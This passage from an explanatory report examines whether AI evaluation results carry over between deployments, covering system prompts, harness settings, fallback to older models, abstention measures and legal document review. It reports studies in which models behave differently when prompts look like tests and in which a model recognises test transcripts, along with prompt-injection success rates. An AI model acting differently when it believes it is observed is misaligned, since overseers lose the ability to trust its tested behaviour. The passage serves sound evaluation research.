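Similarity between old and new inputs also matters, and a new site can measure it. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) examines detectors trained to recognise one language model's writing and then tested on another's. It measures how similar the two models' writing is by training a simple classifier to tell them apart. The more mistakes the classifier made, the better a detector trained on one model tended to do on the other (r = 0.755, so similarity accounts for a little over half of the variation). The thirteenth office could try this with a few hundred documents of its own and a few hundred from the pool. If the classifier can't separate the two sets, that suggests a similar mix. If it can, it may have found an important difference or a trivial one, such as a letterhead. In either case, the check compares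 only the inputs, x, so it misses any change in the right answers.

An office can tell without a classifier when the mix of languages in its inputs changes. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes a joint test by the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did better in English than in any other language tested, and far better than in Yoruba or Swahili. The worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have widened the gap. Llama 3.1 is now an old model, but an office with Swahili-speaking clients would still want results in Swahili.

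### The configuration changes

The three institutes also gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, from a benchmark called GSM8K. All three put eight solved problems in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The American team measured 96.4% correct, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. They then shared their code, read one another's transcripts and found that they had allowed different answer lengths and extracted the final number from the text in different ways. With these differences corrected, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

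Correcting a problem in the testers' software reduced Singapore's error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, although the model had not changed. Pooling the first three results would have given an estimated standard deviation between sites of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 after the correction. Most of the apparent variance between contexts had therefore come from the software.

A second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes some questions whose answers aren't in the passage. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for it. The British institute gave basic instructions with no examples, the Singaporean institute gave basic instructions with four examples, and the American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time refining detailed instructions. Their F1 scores, which combine how much of the right answer the model gives with how little it adds,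 were 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 respectively. No institute had made a mistake this time, and each score was correct for its own configuration. An average of the three would not describe any configuration that the institutes had run.

For agents, the harness is another source of differences in results. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases from agents' logs, which record what agents did at each step. Supplying a missing tool frequently raised performance by more than 10%. A scoring bug in one benchmark understated a model's ability by 16%. In their own study of simulated airline customer service, faulty and ambiguous tasks led to an underestimate of nearly 50% on a measure that requires an agent to succeed at a task in all five attempts.

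Kirgis and colleagues point out that whether a setting counts as an error depends on the claim the score is used to support. If a limit on output stops an agent halfway through a hacking task, the score is an accurate measure of the model with that limit, but not of how well the model can hack. The score may not apply to anyone who sets a higher limit.

#### The system prompt

Most products begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, compares the model without a system prompt on the API (the interface that software developers use) and with one on claude.ai, the company's chat product. Neither version had the extra safeguards that Anthropic runs in production.

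| Test of Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm: conversations handled appropriately throughout | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety: the same | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Election integrity: the same | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |
| Single harmful requests: harmless replies | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Single harmless requests: refusals | 0% | 0.34% |

The prompt made a very large difference to conversations about self-harm but no clear difference to those about elections. Anthropic's reviewers had noticed that the model sometimes acknowledged self-harm as a way to relieve difficult feelings, so before launch the company added wording to the claude.ai prompt to prevent this. A charity that builds a support line on the API doesn't get that wording and would have to write its own. The 94% result is therefore for a different system from the charity's.

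The models' ranking also changed. On the API, the older Fable 5 handled 58% of the self-harm conversations appropriately and Opus 5 handled 69%. In claude.ai, the figures were 100% for Fable 5 and 90% for Opus 5. A buyer who chose by API results would have picked Opus 5, which did worse in claude.ai, although the margins of error on the API figures are wide enough that Opus 5's lead there could be chance.

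When Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 single messages about self-harm through the API, 99.3% of the replies were harmless. A pool made up only of such messages could not have predicted the 60% figure for long conversations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the long conversations have a stricter standard, which requires the model to respond appropriately from beginning to end.

#### Prompts that look like tests

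A model can behave differently in a test than in real use just because the test looks like a test. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote two wordings of each of 20 tasks, most of them requests that a model might refuse. They presented each wording as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, and as a standalone request. They collected seven answers to each version, for a total of 840 per model.

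OLMo-3-Instruct refused 59% of the time when the prompt mentioned an evaluation, 55% when it mentioned a live user and 47.5% when it mentioned neither. It gave harmful help in 3.6% of answers under the evaluation wording and 7.1% under the live-user wording, so a safety test whose prompts mentioned an evaluation would have found about half as much harmful help as one whose prompts mentioned a live user. In contrast, three other models, from Mistral, Microsoft and Meta, refused 9 to 20 percentage points more often when the prompt mentioned a live user than when it mentioned an evaluation.

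This is a small pilot. A single task produced 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful answers, and when Burnat and Davidson had a second model judge all the answers, OLMo's pattern remained but most of the contrast with the other models disappeared. If the direction of the effect does vary by model, no standard correction could convert test results into deployment results, and each model would need its own comparison.

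Larger models can also recognise tests that aren't labelled as tests. UK AISI examined Claude Opus 5 before its release, and Anthropic published the findings in the July system card. When shown a record from real use and a synthetic imitation of it, the model correctly identified which was which 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one evaluation, it mentioned without being asked that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs. UK AISI doesn't know whether models act on such suspicions without mentioning them, so it isn't confident that good behaviour in its tests represents behaviour in deployment. Adding results from more sites wouldn't resolve this uncertainty if the model could recognise the tests at all of them.

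#### Settings that change by themselves

Testers can also lose track of a setting. Gray Swan, a security company that tests Anthropic's models for prompt injection, ran some tests that were meant to have "thinking" (extended reasoning before the model acts) turned off. But Anthropic had changed its API so that the newest models think unless a developer explicitly turns thinking off. As a result, the models were thinking in runs that earlier system cards had labelled as without thinking.

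After the correction, Opus 5's attempt-level attack success rate on computer use without thinking was 3.57%, compared with 0.39% in the July card. Anthropic changed other parts of the test between the two cards, so the setting may not account for the whole difference. With thinking on, however, the rate fell from 0.54% to 0.18%, so the other changes didn't make the test harder in both modes. An organisation that wrote its software before the default changed could have switched its model to a different mode without changing its code.

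### Another model answers

Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers. The two have the same weights, the numbers a network learns in training, and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 runs behind classifiers that look for requests on dangerous subjects. When a classifier flags a request, an older model can answer instead, which is called fallback. Claude Opus 4.8 is the substitute for hacking requests and Opus 5 for biology requests. According to *Behold Mythos!*, customers of the earlier Fable 5 could choose a refusal instead of fallback, and users saw a notice when fallback happened.

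Fallback is uncommon in ordinary use. Data Science Dojo gives Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 as fewer than 5% of sessions. In September's coding test of prompt injection, it was nearly universal. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid answer. Among those, 9.77% of attacks succeeded. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and no attack on those succeeded. The overall figure is a weighted average:

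0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 9.3%

Anthropic reported 9.26% for Fable 5.1, so nearly all of the measured weakness belongs to Opus 4.8. (A stronger coding attacker in the same card also succeeded only through the substitute.)

Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself without a failure, but this does not show that it is safe whenever it answers for itself. The rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.8% if the requests were a random sample. However, these were the requests the classifier let through, so they may have contained the attacks that looked least like hacking, and perhaps worked least well. How Fable 5.1 would have handled the other 95% of requests is unknown.

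An attack whose text sets off the classifier in a test will probably set it off in use, and then the substitute's failure rate applies. A deployer can't multiply 9.77% by the 5% of ordinary sessions that set off the classifier and expect about one attack in 200 to succeed, because the 5% is an average over everything people do with the model.

The effect of falling back to a substitute model varies with the test. In the browser test, 11% of attempts on Fable 5.1 fell back to Opus 4.8, and these produced 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About 17% of attempts succeeded when Opus 4.8 answered, compared with about 1% when Fable 5.1 did. On a benchmark of fixed attacks that Gray Swan built with government institutes, fallback happened in 23% of runs and made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time with the substitute and 0.07% without it.

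#### From 0.45% to 9.70%

In the July card, Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 0.45% in the coding test. In the September card, Fable 5, which has the same weights, had a rate of 9.70%. Both tests used the same number of scenarios and attempts, and both models had thinking turned on. The results for the other models in the two cards help explain the increase.

| Model (all thinking) | July | September | Answered by Opus 4.8 in September |
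|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in July, Fable 5 in September | 0.45%, 8 of 40 scenarios | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 99% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 57% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | None |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | Not listed | |

The column headings in the two cards point to a possible reason for the change in results. July's figures are for models "without safeguards". September's are for models without one kind of safeguard, the probes that look for injected instructions, and come from the first tests to include fallback. Sonnet 5 serves as a control because it never fell back. Its results hardly changed, although a harder set of attacks should have raised its rate too. The other two models got worse, and the one with more fallback got much worse.

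Fallback probably explains most of the jump, but not all of the figures. Opus 4.8 gave 99% of the answers, so Fable 5 should have scored near that model's own 7.03%, but it scored 9.70%. The figures for Opus 5 don't fit a fixed failure rate for the substitute either. If Opus 5 failed on 0.56% of the requests it answered itself, the substitute must have failed on about 4% of those it passed on, less than half the rate for requests passed on by Fable 5.1. Different classifiers may pass on different requests, or the substitute may behave differently when it takes over a task partway through.

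The 0.45% figure first appeared in June, in the card published at the launch of both models. Anthropic had sensibly tested only Mythos 5, to separate the model's behaviour from the effects of the safeguards. The company then reasoned that Fable 5 "inherits these gains" because it has the same core model, and called it the most robust of its generally available models. Fallback was supposed to add protection, but in the September coding test it exposed users to a model that was easier to attack. Sonnet 5, which is also generally available, did far better in that test.

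Anthropic's launch announcement made a similar inference about alignment, meaning roughly whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It said Fable 5's level "will be similar" because the two were the same underlying model. This inference held up better. In the September audit, fallback made Fable 5.1 only slightly worse, because the substitute models agreed to some requests that the newer model would have refused. Anthropic had argued in July, about Opus 5, that a system with fallback can still be safer overall, since the older model is less able to help with anything dangerous. That argument concerns users who want to do harm, and has little relevance to users whose agents obey instructions in a stranger's email.

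Fallback is at least visible, but at the launch in June Anthropic also planned to limit help with frontier AI development without telling the user, by altering prompts or adjusting the model itself. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and dropped the plan within 48 hours. If the plan had gone ahead, a customer could have recorded every setting correctly and still not have known which system produced a given answer.

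### When two results are about the same system

Two results describe the same system only if everything that could affect the measured behaviour matches, so sharing a product name or weights is not enough. Some mismatches are much easier to correct than others.

| What has to match | If it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Types of input and their shares | Reweight the old results, provided that every type occurs in them |
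| The definition of a right answer | Mark a sample again under the new definition |
| Scoring: how software extracts answers, and who or what judges them | Rescore the stored outputs |
| The model that answered each request | Separate the results by model, and check that the same kinds of request would go to each |
| System prompt, worked examples and any sign of a test | Run both versions on the same inputs |
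| Thinking mode, length limits, tools and the rest of the harness | Run both versions on the same inputs |
| Safeguards that were switched on | Run the complete system as customers will get it |

The first four repairs depend on detailed records, because a pool that stores only final scores can't be rescored or split by answering model. Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping everything the agent received, each step it took, and the grader's instructions and decision. For a product that can fall back to another model, the record also has to name the model that gave each answer. Without that information, readers would have attributed the 9.26% reported for Fable 5.1 to that model alone.

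A difference in configuration can affect some measures and not others. The claude.ai prompt had no clear effect on election integrity, so an office interested only in that measure could have used the result with or without the prompt. But Anthropic knew this only because it had tested both versions. Until someone has tested both configurations, they should count as separate contexts in the pool, and the difference between them belongs in the between-context variance.

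## Whether abstention rates carry over

The evidence supports only limited transfer of abstention rates between deployments. A model's abstention rate on one kind of question may carry over if the prompt, settings and model version stay the same, but its overall rate usually won't. Broader transfer might seem likely because declining to answer when information is missing looks like a general tendency of a model, with little connection to any particular office, and because people who ask unanswerable questions mostly do so by mistake rather than to defeat the test.

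Suppose the twelve offices also let staff ask the model questions about case files. Most questions have an answer in the file, such as the date a lease ends. When the file has no answer, because a page is missing or the lease never set a date, the model should decline to answer.

### What testers count

Suppose the offices test the model on 2,000 such questions, 100 of which are unanswerable. The model declines 70 of the unanswerable questions and 57 of the 1,900 answerable ones.

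| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall abstention rate | All abstentions ÷ all questions | 127/2,000 = 6.4% |
| Abstention recall | Correct abstentions ÷ unanswerable questions | 70/100 = 70% |
| False abstention rate | Abstentions on answerable questions ÷ answerable questions | 57/1,900 = 3% |
| Abstention precision | Correct abstentions ÷ all abstentions | 70/127 = 55% |

Recall is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions, and the false abstention rate is the abstention rate on answerable ones. Precision combines both kinds of question, so it also depends on what share of the test questions are unanswerable.

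Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures something different with its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Every question in it has a right answer, so a model should decline only when it doesn't know that answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as:

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

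The hallucination rate's denominator contains every question the model did not answer correctly, so the rate measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 10 wrong and 2 partly right, and declines 28. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 10 of its 72 answers (14%) are wrong.

A model could reach a hallucination rate of zero by declining every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the benchmark's original version, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates in the 2025 paper (26%) but answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

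### Why pooling looks promising

The original benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The model answers without documents or tools, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. When Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models, each model's score hardly changed. For a model that misses 2,000 questions, sampling noise shifts the hallucination rate by only about two percentage points in either direction.

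Models differ by far more than that. On version 1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed on 50%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59%, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). An office that wants a model to decline to answer when it doesn't know has a good reason to try Argon first, because the 55-point gap between Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra could shrink a good deal on other questions without changing their order.

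*AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models between scores on the questions Artificial Analysis publishes and scores on those it keeps private. This supports pooling less than it appears to, because Jackson and colleagues selected the original version's public questions so that results on them would match results on the full set. An automated agent also wrote all the questions in the same way, whereas a new deployment's questions come from a different source.

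A breakdown by subject would be a better test. In the 2025 paper, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. An overall ranking would therefore have misled some buyers.

However, the breakdown uses the benchmark's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. That score can change even when a model's tendency to guess doesn't. Suppose a model gets 40% of business questions right and 30% wrong and declines the rest, for a net score of 10. On law it gets 60% right and 20% wrong and declines the rest, for a net score of 40. In both subjects, it guesses on half the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The published breakdown fits either a constant hallucination rate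 in each model or rates that vary widely between subjects.

The rates are less stable across settings and versions. Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon's stronger successor, had a rate of 11% with high reasoning effort and 4% with medium effort. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced. A company's reputation also goes out of date quickly. When the benchmark was new, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top net score because it answered more questions correctly, but it guessed often, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Less than a year later, a Google model had the lowest rate among large models.

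### When the share of unanswerable questions changes

Even if a model's conditional rates stay exactly the same, its overall abstention rate changes with the questions people ask:

overall abstention rate = u × recall + (1 − u) × false abstention rate

Here u is the share of unanswerable questions. This is the transport formula with two types of input. In the offices' test, u was 5%. Suppose it is 30% at the thirteenth office, where clients often email incomplete files.

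| | Twelve offices | Thirteenth office |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | 5% | 30% |
| Abstention recall | 70% | 70% |
| False abstention rate | 3% | 3% |
| Overall abstention rate | 6.4% | 23.1% |
| Abstention precision | 55% | 91% |

The model handles each class of question as it did before, and 91% of its abstentions are correct. A managing partner who expected an abstention rate of 6.4% and saw 23.1% would be wrong to decide that the model had become too cautious and instruct it to answer more often.

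A matching overall rate can mislead her more seriously. If recall at her office were only 14%, the overall rate would be 0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 3% = 6.3%, almost the same as in the pool. But the model would invent answers to 258 of every 1,000 questions, compared with 15 in the twelve offices. She couldn't distinguish this from a successful transfer using the overall rate alone.

To tell them apart, she could have a lawyer check 200 questions against the files. That would measure the share of unanswerable questions to within about six percentage points. About 60 of the 200 should be unanswerable, enough to measure recall to within about 12 points and easily distinguish 70% from 14%.

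Similarly, high abstention precision on a benchmark with many unanswerable questions does not guarantee high precision in an office that gets few of them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models' abstention precision was generally high. Half the questions in three of its datasets were unanswerable, because they were copies of answerable mathematics and science questions with the necessary context deleted. With that share of unanswerable questions, the model in the example would have a precision of 96%. In the twelve offices, its precision is 55%, so nearly half its abstentions would be on answerable questions and would waste a lawyer's time.

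### When the unanswerable questions are of another kind

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They group these into six kinds:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail.
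- The user's intention is unclear.

In one example, an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog but doesn't mention its weight, which determines the dose. A model could abstain by asking for the weight, since the benchmark counts a request for clarification as abstention.

Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. No model came first on every dataset. For example, OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, but not in general. Accuracy also did not reliably predict how well a model abstained, since more accurate models abstained better on mathematics problems with missing information but worse on questions about recent events.

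All these models are now old, so their recall figures are a poor guide to current products. The range across datasets is still a strong reason not to treat recall as one number per model. If the 20 datasets were 20 offices, a prediction interval for recall at the next office would probably cover most of the scale from 0 to 100%. Real offices should differ less, because each receives several kinds of unanswerable question and the differences between kinds partly average out.

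In the invented example, suppose two thirds of the unanswerable questions in the pool concern missing pages, and the model declines 95% of those. The other third assume something false, such as a break clause in a lease that has none, and the model declines only 20%. Average recall is 70%, but at an office where the proportions are reversed, the same model's recall falls to 45%. An office that records the two kinds separately can predict this fall. As with handwriting, rates may also differ within a kind, since a model may detect a blank page far more often than an almost legible one.

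#### Deciding what counts as an abstention

Some of the apparent difference in abstention rates between deployments may come from how answers are graded. AbstentionBench counts an answer with caveats, or one that covers only part of the question, as an abstention. AA-Omniscience grades partial answers separately and excludes them from its count of questions not attempted. Two offices, each using a different one of these definitions, could report different rates for identical answers.

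Kirichenko and colleagues use another language model as the judge, and it correctly labelled 88% of a sample that people had also labelled. Suppose it wrongly labels 12% of abstentions and 12% of direct answers. A true recall of 70% would then appear as 65%, which is close enough for many purposes. But a true false abstention rate of 3% would appear as 14%, because the judge would mislabel 12% of the direct answers, which make up the other 97%. An office needs a better judge, or a correction based on hand-labelled answers, before it can compare small rates.

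Using the same judge everywhere at least makes results easier to compare. Chaudhuri notes in *Trustworthy AI in Context* that OpenAI used AbstentionBench in its safety report on GPT-5 and that UK AISI added it to Inspect, the institute's testing software. Document sorting largely avoids the problem, because software can count how often the model chose "unclear".

### When the prompt offers an "Unknown" option

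Giving a model a way to decline can make it decline questions it could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models questions with known answers from six datasets, first with the original options and then with "Unknown" added. In two of the datasets, FLD and FOLIO, the model had to decide whether a conclusion was true or false given some statements. The other four contained multiple-choice questions about logic (LogiQA), medicine (MedQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school science (ARC).

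| Share answered "Unknown" | FLD | FOLIO | LogiQA | MedQA | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69.4% | 22.2% | 5.6% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.4% | 19.4% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 38.6% | 15.4% | 7.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

All of these answers were false abstentions, since every question had a right answer among the original options. The extra option reduced average accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on the true/false questions but made little difference on the multiple-choice questions.

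The table offers some support for pooling. GPT-5.4-nano abstained most on five of the six datasets, so its rank carried over fairly well, although with about 500 questions in each set, several of the smaller gaps amount to only a few answers. Its abstention rate did not carry over. An office that used the 1% rate on ARC to predict the rate on FLD would have been wrong by a factor of about 70, even with the same model and the same extra option.

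Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular". The models chose it almost as often, so the presence of an extra option mattered more than its wording. One response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The effect also remained when the true/false questions were relabelled with letters to look like multiple choice. Models abstained more on harder questions, and the effect was smaller in larger models of one family, so it may be weaker in the most capable models.

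Ling and colleagues call the effect "abstention inflation" and argue that much of it doesn't reflect genuine uncertainty. When they removed the option to abstain and asked the abandoned questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, 66% means it knew about a third of the answers. A lawyer who would rather look something up than rely on a guess would have welcomed many of those abstentions.

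Sorting documents into categories is closer to the multiple-choice sets, so the "unclear" option may have inflated the twelve offices' 3% abstention rate only slightly. Asking whether a letter is privileged under a set of rules is closer to FLD and FOLIO, and an office that adds "unclear" to that question could see far more abstention. The office should run the prompt with and without "unclear" on the same letters. In its Decision Index, Artificial Analysis tests for a related weakness by checking whether a model's decision changes when the options are moved or reworded.

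Instructions can also improve abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described when to abstain, and it raised recall without much loss of precision.

### When training or reasoning changes

A model's abstention rates can change between versions while its other abilities stay much the same. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they came from. The reasoning versions were better at solving problems but 24% worse at abstaining on average. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one dataset.

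This means a change in training or reasoning effort is a reason to measure abstention again. It doesn't mean reasoning models are bad at abstaining in general. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% with high reasoning effort, although that figure covers questions that have an answer the model lacks, rather than questions with no answer.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, show that training on a single example can change how often a model abstains. The example asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the price per minute only after the sixteenth minute, so it can't be answered. Li and Gu instructed a frozen copy of the model to answer questions that were answerable from the given information and abstain from the others. The model being trained, which didn't have this instruction, wrote 32 attempts at the problem, and the training moved its word probabilities toward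 those of the instructed copy. They repeated this ten times without ever supplying a correct answer.

For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the results on 744 other questions were:

| Qwen3-4B | Correct on answerable questions | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction, no training | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
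| After ten updates on one problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

The improvement extended to history and graduate-level science. It disappeared when Li and Gu restored the missing price and trained on the resulting answerable problem, so the improvement depended on the information being missing. They argue that the model could already detect missing information and that training mainly changed whether it acted on what it detected. If so, abstention depends partly on a threshold that a developer can move without teaching the model anything new. Larger commercial models may not respond in the same way, but such a change could easily go unnoticed in a pool that records only a product name.

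The trained model also isn't better for every deployment. Just over half the test questions were unanswerable, and the trained model responded correctly to 86.6% of all questions, compared with 66.9% for the original. If the same conditional rates applied at an office with 5% unanswerable questions, the order would reverse:

- original model: 0.95 × 90.6% + 0.05 × 47.0% = 88.4%
- after training: 0.95 × 87.1% + 0.05 × 86.1% = 87.1%

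If a needless abstention were as harmful as an invented answer, the original model would do better than the trained one at any office where fewer than about 8% of questions were unanswerable. At a law office an invented answer usually does more harm, which favours the trained model. Using the instruction without any training would do best at the office with 5% unanswerable questions, scoring 89.5%. With pooled conditional rates, each office could make this comparison using its own mix of questions and the harm each error would do there.

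### When someone gains from an answer or an abstention

Developers have a reason to care about benchmark scores, and the scoring rule affects when guessing raises them. If only correct answers count, a model scores best by always guessing. AA-Omniscience's net score gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 50%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, which would lower the threshold to one third.

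An office may want a very different threshold. If a wrong date in a court filing does nine times as much harm as a correct date does good, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 90%. A model tuned for the leaderboard would answer too often for that office's needs.

Artificial Analysis has increased the weight of private test sets in its overall index "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Private questions stop a developer from training on the answers, but the developer can still tune the model's general willingness to guess, and the new threshold applies to private questions as well.

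Vendors and offices can have similar motives. A vendor that promises to handle 95% of questions without a lawyer has a reason to discourage abstention, so the pool might receive a low abstention rate that looks good but comes from a model that invents answers. Publishing recall next to the overall rate makes this harder to hide, as long as someone other than the vendor decides which questions are unanswerable.

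At the thirteenth office, outsiders can influence abstention too. If "unclear" sends a document to a clerk, a sender who wants to avoid human attention benefits when the model answers confidently, while another sender might want to overload the clerk and benefit when the model declines. Ling and colleagues changed abstention with a single irrelevant word in the prompt, so abstention can respond to features unrelated to the evidence. Their experiment doesn't show how often such an attempt would work, because it had no attacker and an outsider can normally change only the document, not the prompt.

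A sender can also exploit a known weakness without hiding any instruction in the document. In the invented example, the model declines 70% of unanswerable questions on average but only 20% of those that assume something false. Someone who knows this can write a letter that mentions a break clause that doesn't exist, so that staff who rely on the letter ask the model about the clause.

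## Document review when authors have reason to deceive

The same model can classify or summarise leases, research manuscripts, job applications and safety certificates. The task is nearly the same each time, but the documents differ in who wrote them and what the writer gains if the model gets it wrong.

| Documents | Usual author | What the author gains from a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and files in a lawsuit | Employees, mostly before the dispute | Usually nothing |
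| Research manuscripts | Researchers seeking publication | A better review |
| Job applications | Applicants | A higher place on the shortlist |
| Price quotes, inspection notes, safety data sheets | Suppliers and contractors | A contract, or a product that passes |

A pool could combine results from all four rows if the task were all that mattered. Lawsuits are the natural baseline because few of the people who wrote the documents were writing for the reviewer, and lawyers have long experience checking the results.

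### How lawyers check a review

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can request documents from the other. A large company may have to search millions of emails and files, of which perhaps a few per cent are relevant. Software now sorts many of these collections, and lawyers mainly read the documents it selects.

Lawyers are poor judges of how much a search has missed. In a 1985 study, experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the searches had found about 20%. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites that result in a guide to measuring the gap. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. Of the guide's five measures, the two that matter most here are recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found, and elusion, the share of discarded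 documents that are relevant.

Low elusion is easy to mistake for high recall. In one of the guide's examples, a collection of 500,000 documents contains about 10,000 relevant ones. The review selects 8,500 documents and discards the other 491,500. Lawyers then read a random sample of 1,500 discards and find 10 relevant documents, so estimated elusion is 0.67%. At that rate, the discards contain about 3,300 relevant documents, and recall is only 67%. Because the sample contained only 10 relevant documents, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from 41% to 83%.

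In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a federal court in Illinois ordered a more thorough check. For a review that used software, the sample had 3,000 documents: 500 that the review had marked relevant, 500 that human reviewers had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review. A lawyer who knew the case had to judge all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Scaling the counts up to the full groups gives:

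estimated recall = relevant documents found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected by people + wrongly excluded by software)

The court considered recall of 70 to 80% consistent with an adequate review, but did not treat recall alone as sufficient. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were important or merely repeated what they already had.

The same protocol applied to reviews done entirely by people, with the sample split differently. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) defends this approach against vendors who would validate only the software and exempt keyword searches and manual review. Recall measures how well a particular review went, whatever technology the lawyers used. Ahmadia and colleagues treat a validation result as evidence about one configuration on one document population, and advise considering a new validation if the prompt, the model or the population changes.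 A good result in one lawsuit may therefore help a firm choose software for the next, but the firm still needs to validate that review with a new sample.

Firms would save a lot if pooled validation evidence transferred to new deployments. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that the sample needed to estimate recall grows as relevant documents become rarer. Estimating recall to within five percentage points takes about 385 relevant documents. If 2% of a collection is relevant, lawyers have to read a sample of about 19,000 documents to find that many.

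### What a clean sample of discards shows

If the 1,500 sampled discards had contained no relevant documents, then by the rule of three, at most about 0.2% of all discards would be relevant, with 95% confidence. That still allows for about 980 missed documents. Recall would be at least 90% if the collection holds 10,000 relevant documents, but could be as low as 51% if it holds only 2,000.

The 0.2% limit on the miss rate holds for the collection the lawyers sampled, whatever the authors intended, as long as the lawyer reading the sample isn't also deceived. The authors had finished writing before anyone drew the sample, so they couldn't respond to it. Using the limit to predict the miss rate elsewhere requires the stronger assumption that nobody wrote the new documents to mislead the reviewer. Old business emails mostly satisfy this assumption, because an employee who used vague language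 to hide misconduct was hiding it from colleagues or investigators and probably wasn't thinking about how a language model would classify the message.

Even within the sampled collection, a low miss rate gives little protection against a few carefully written documents. If five of the 491,500 discarded documents were written to get past the model, a random sample of 1,500 would have about a 1.5% chance of containing any of them. Those five might decide the case, which is a good reason for the court's refusal to rely on recall alone.

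### Manuscripts with hidden instructions

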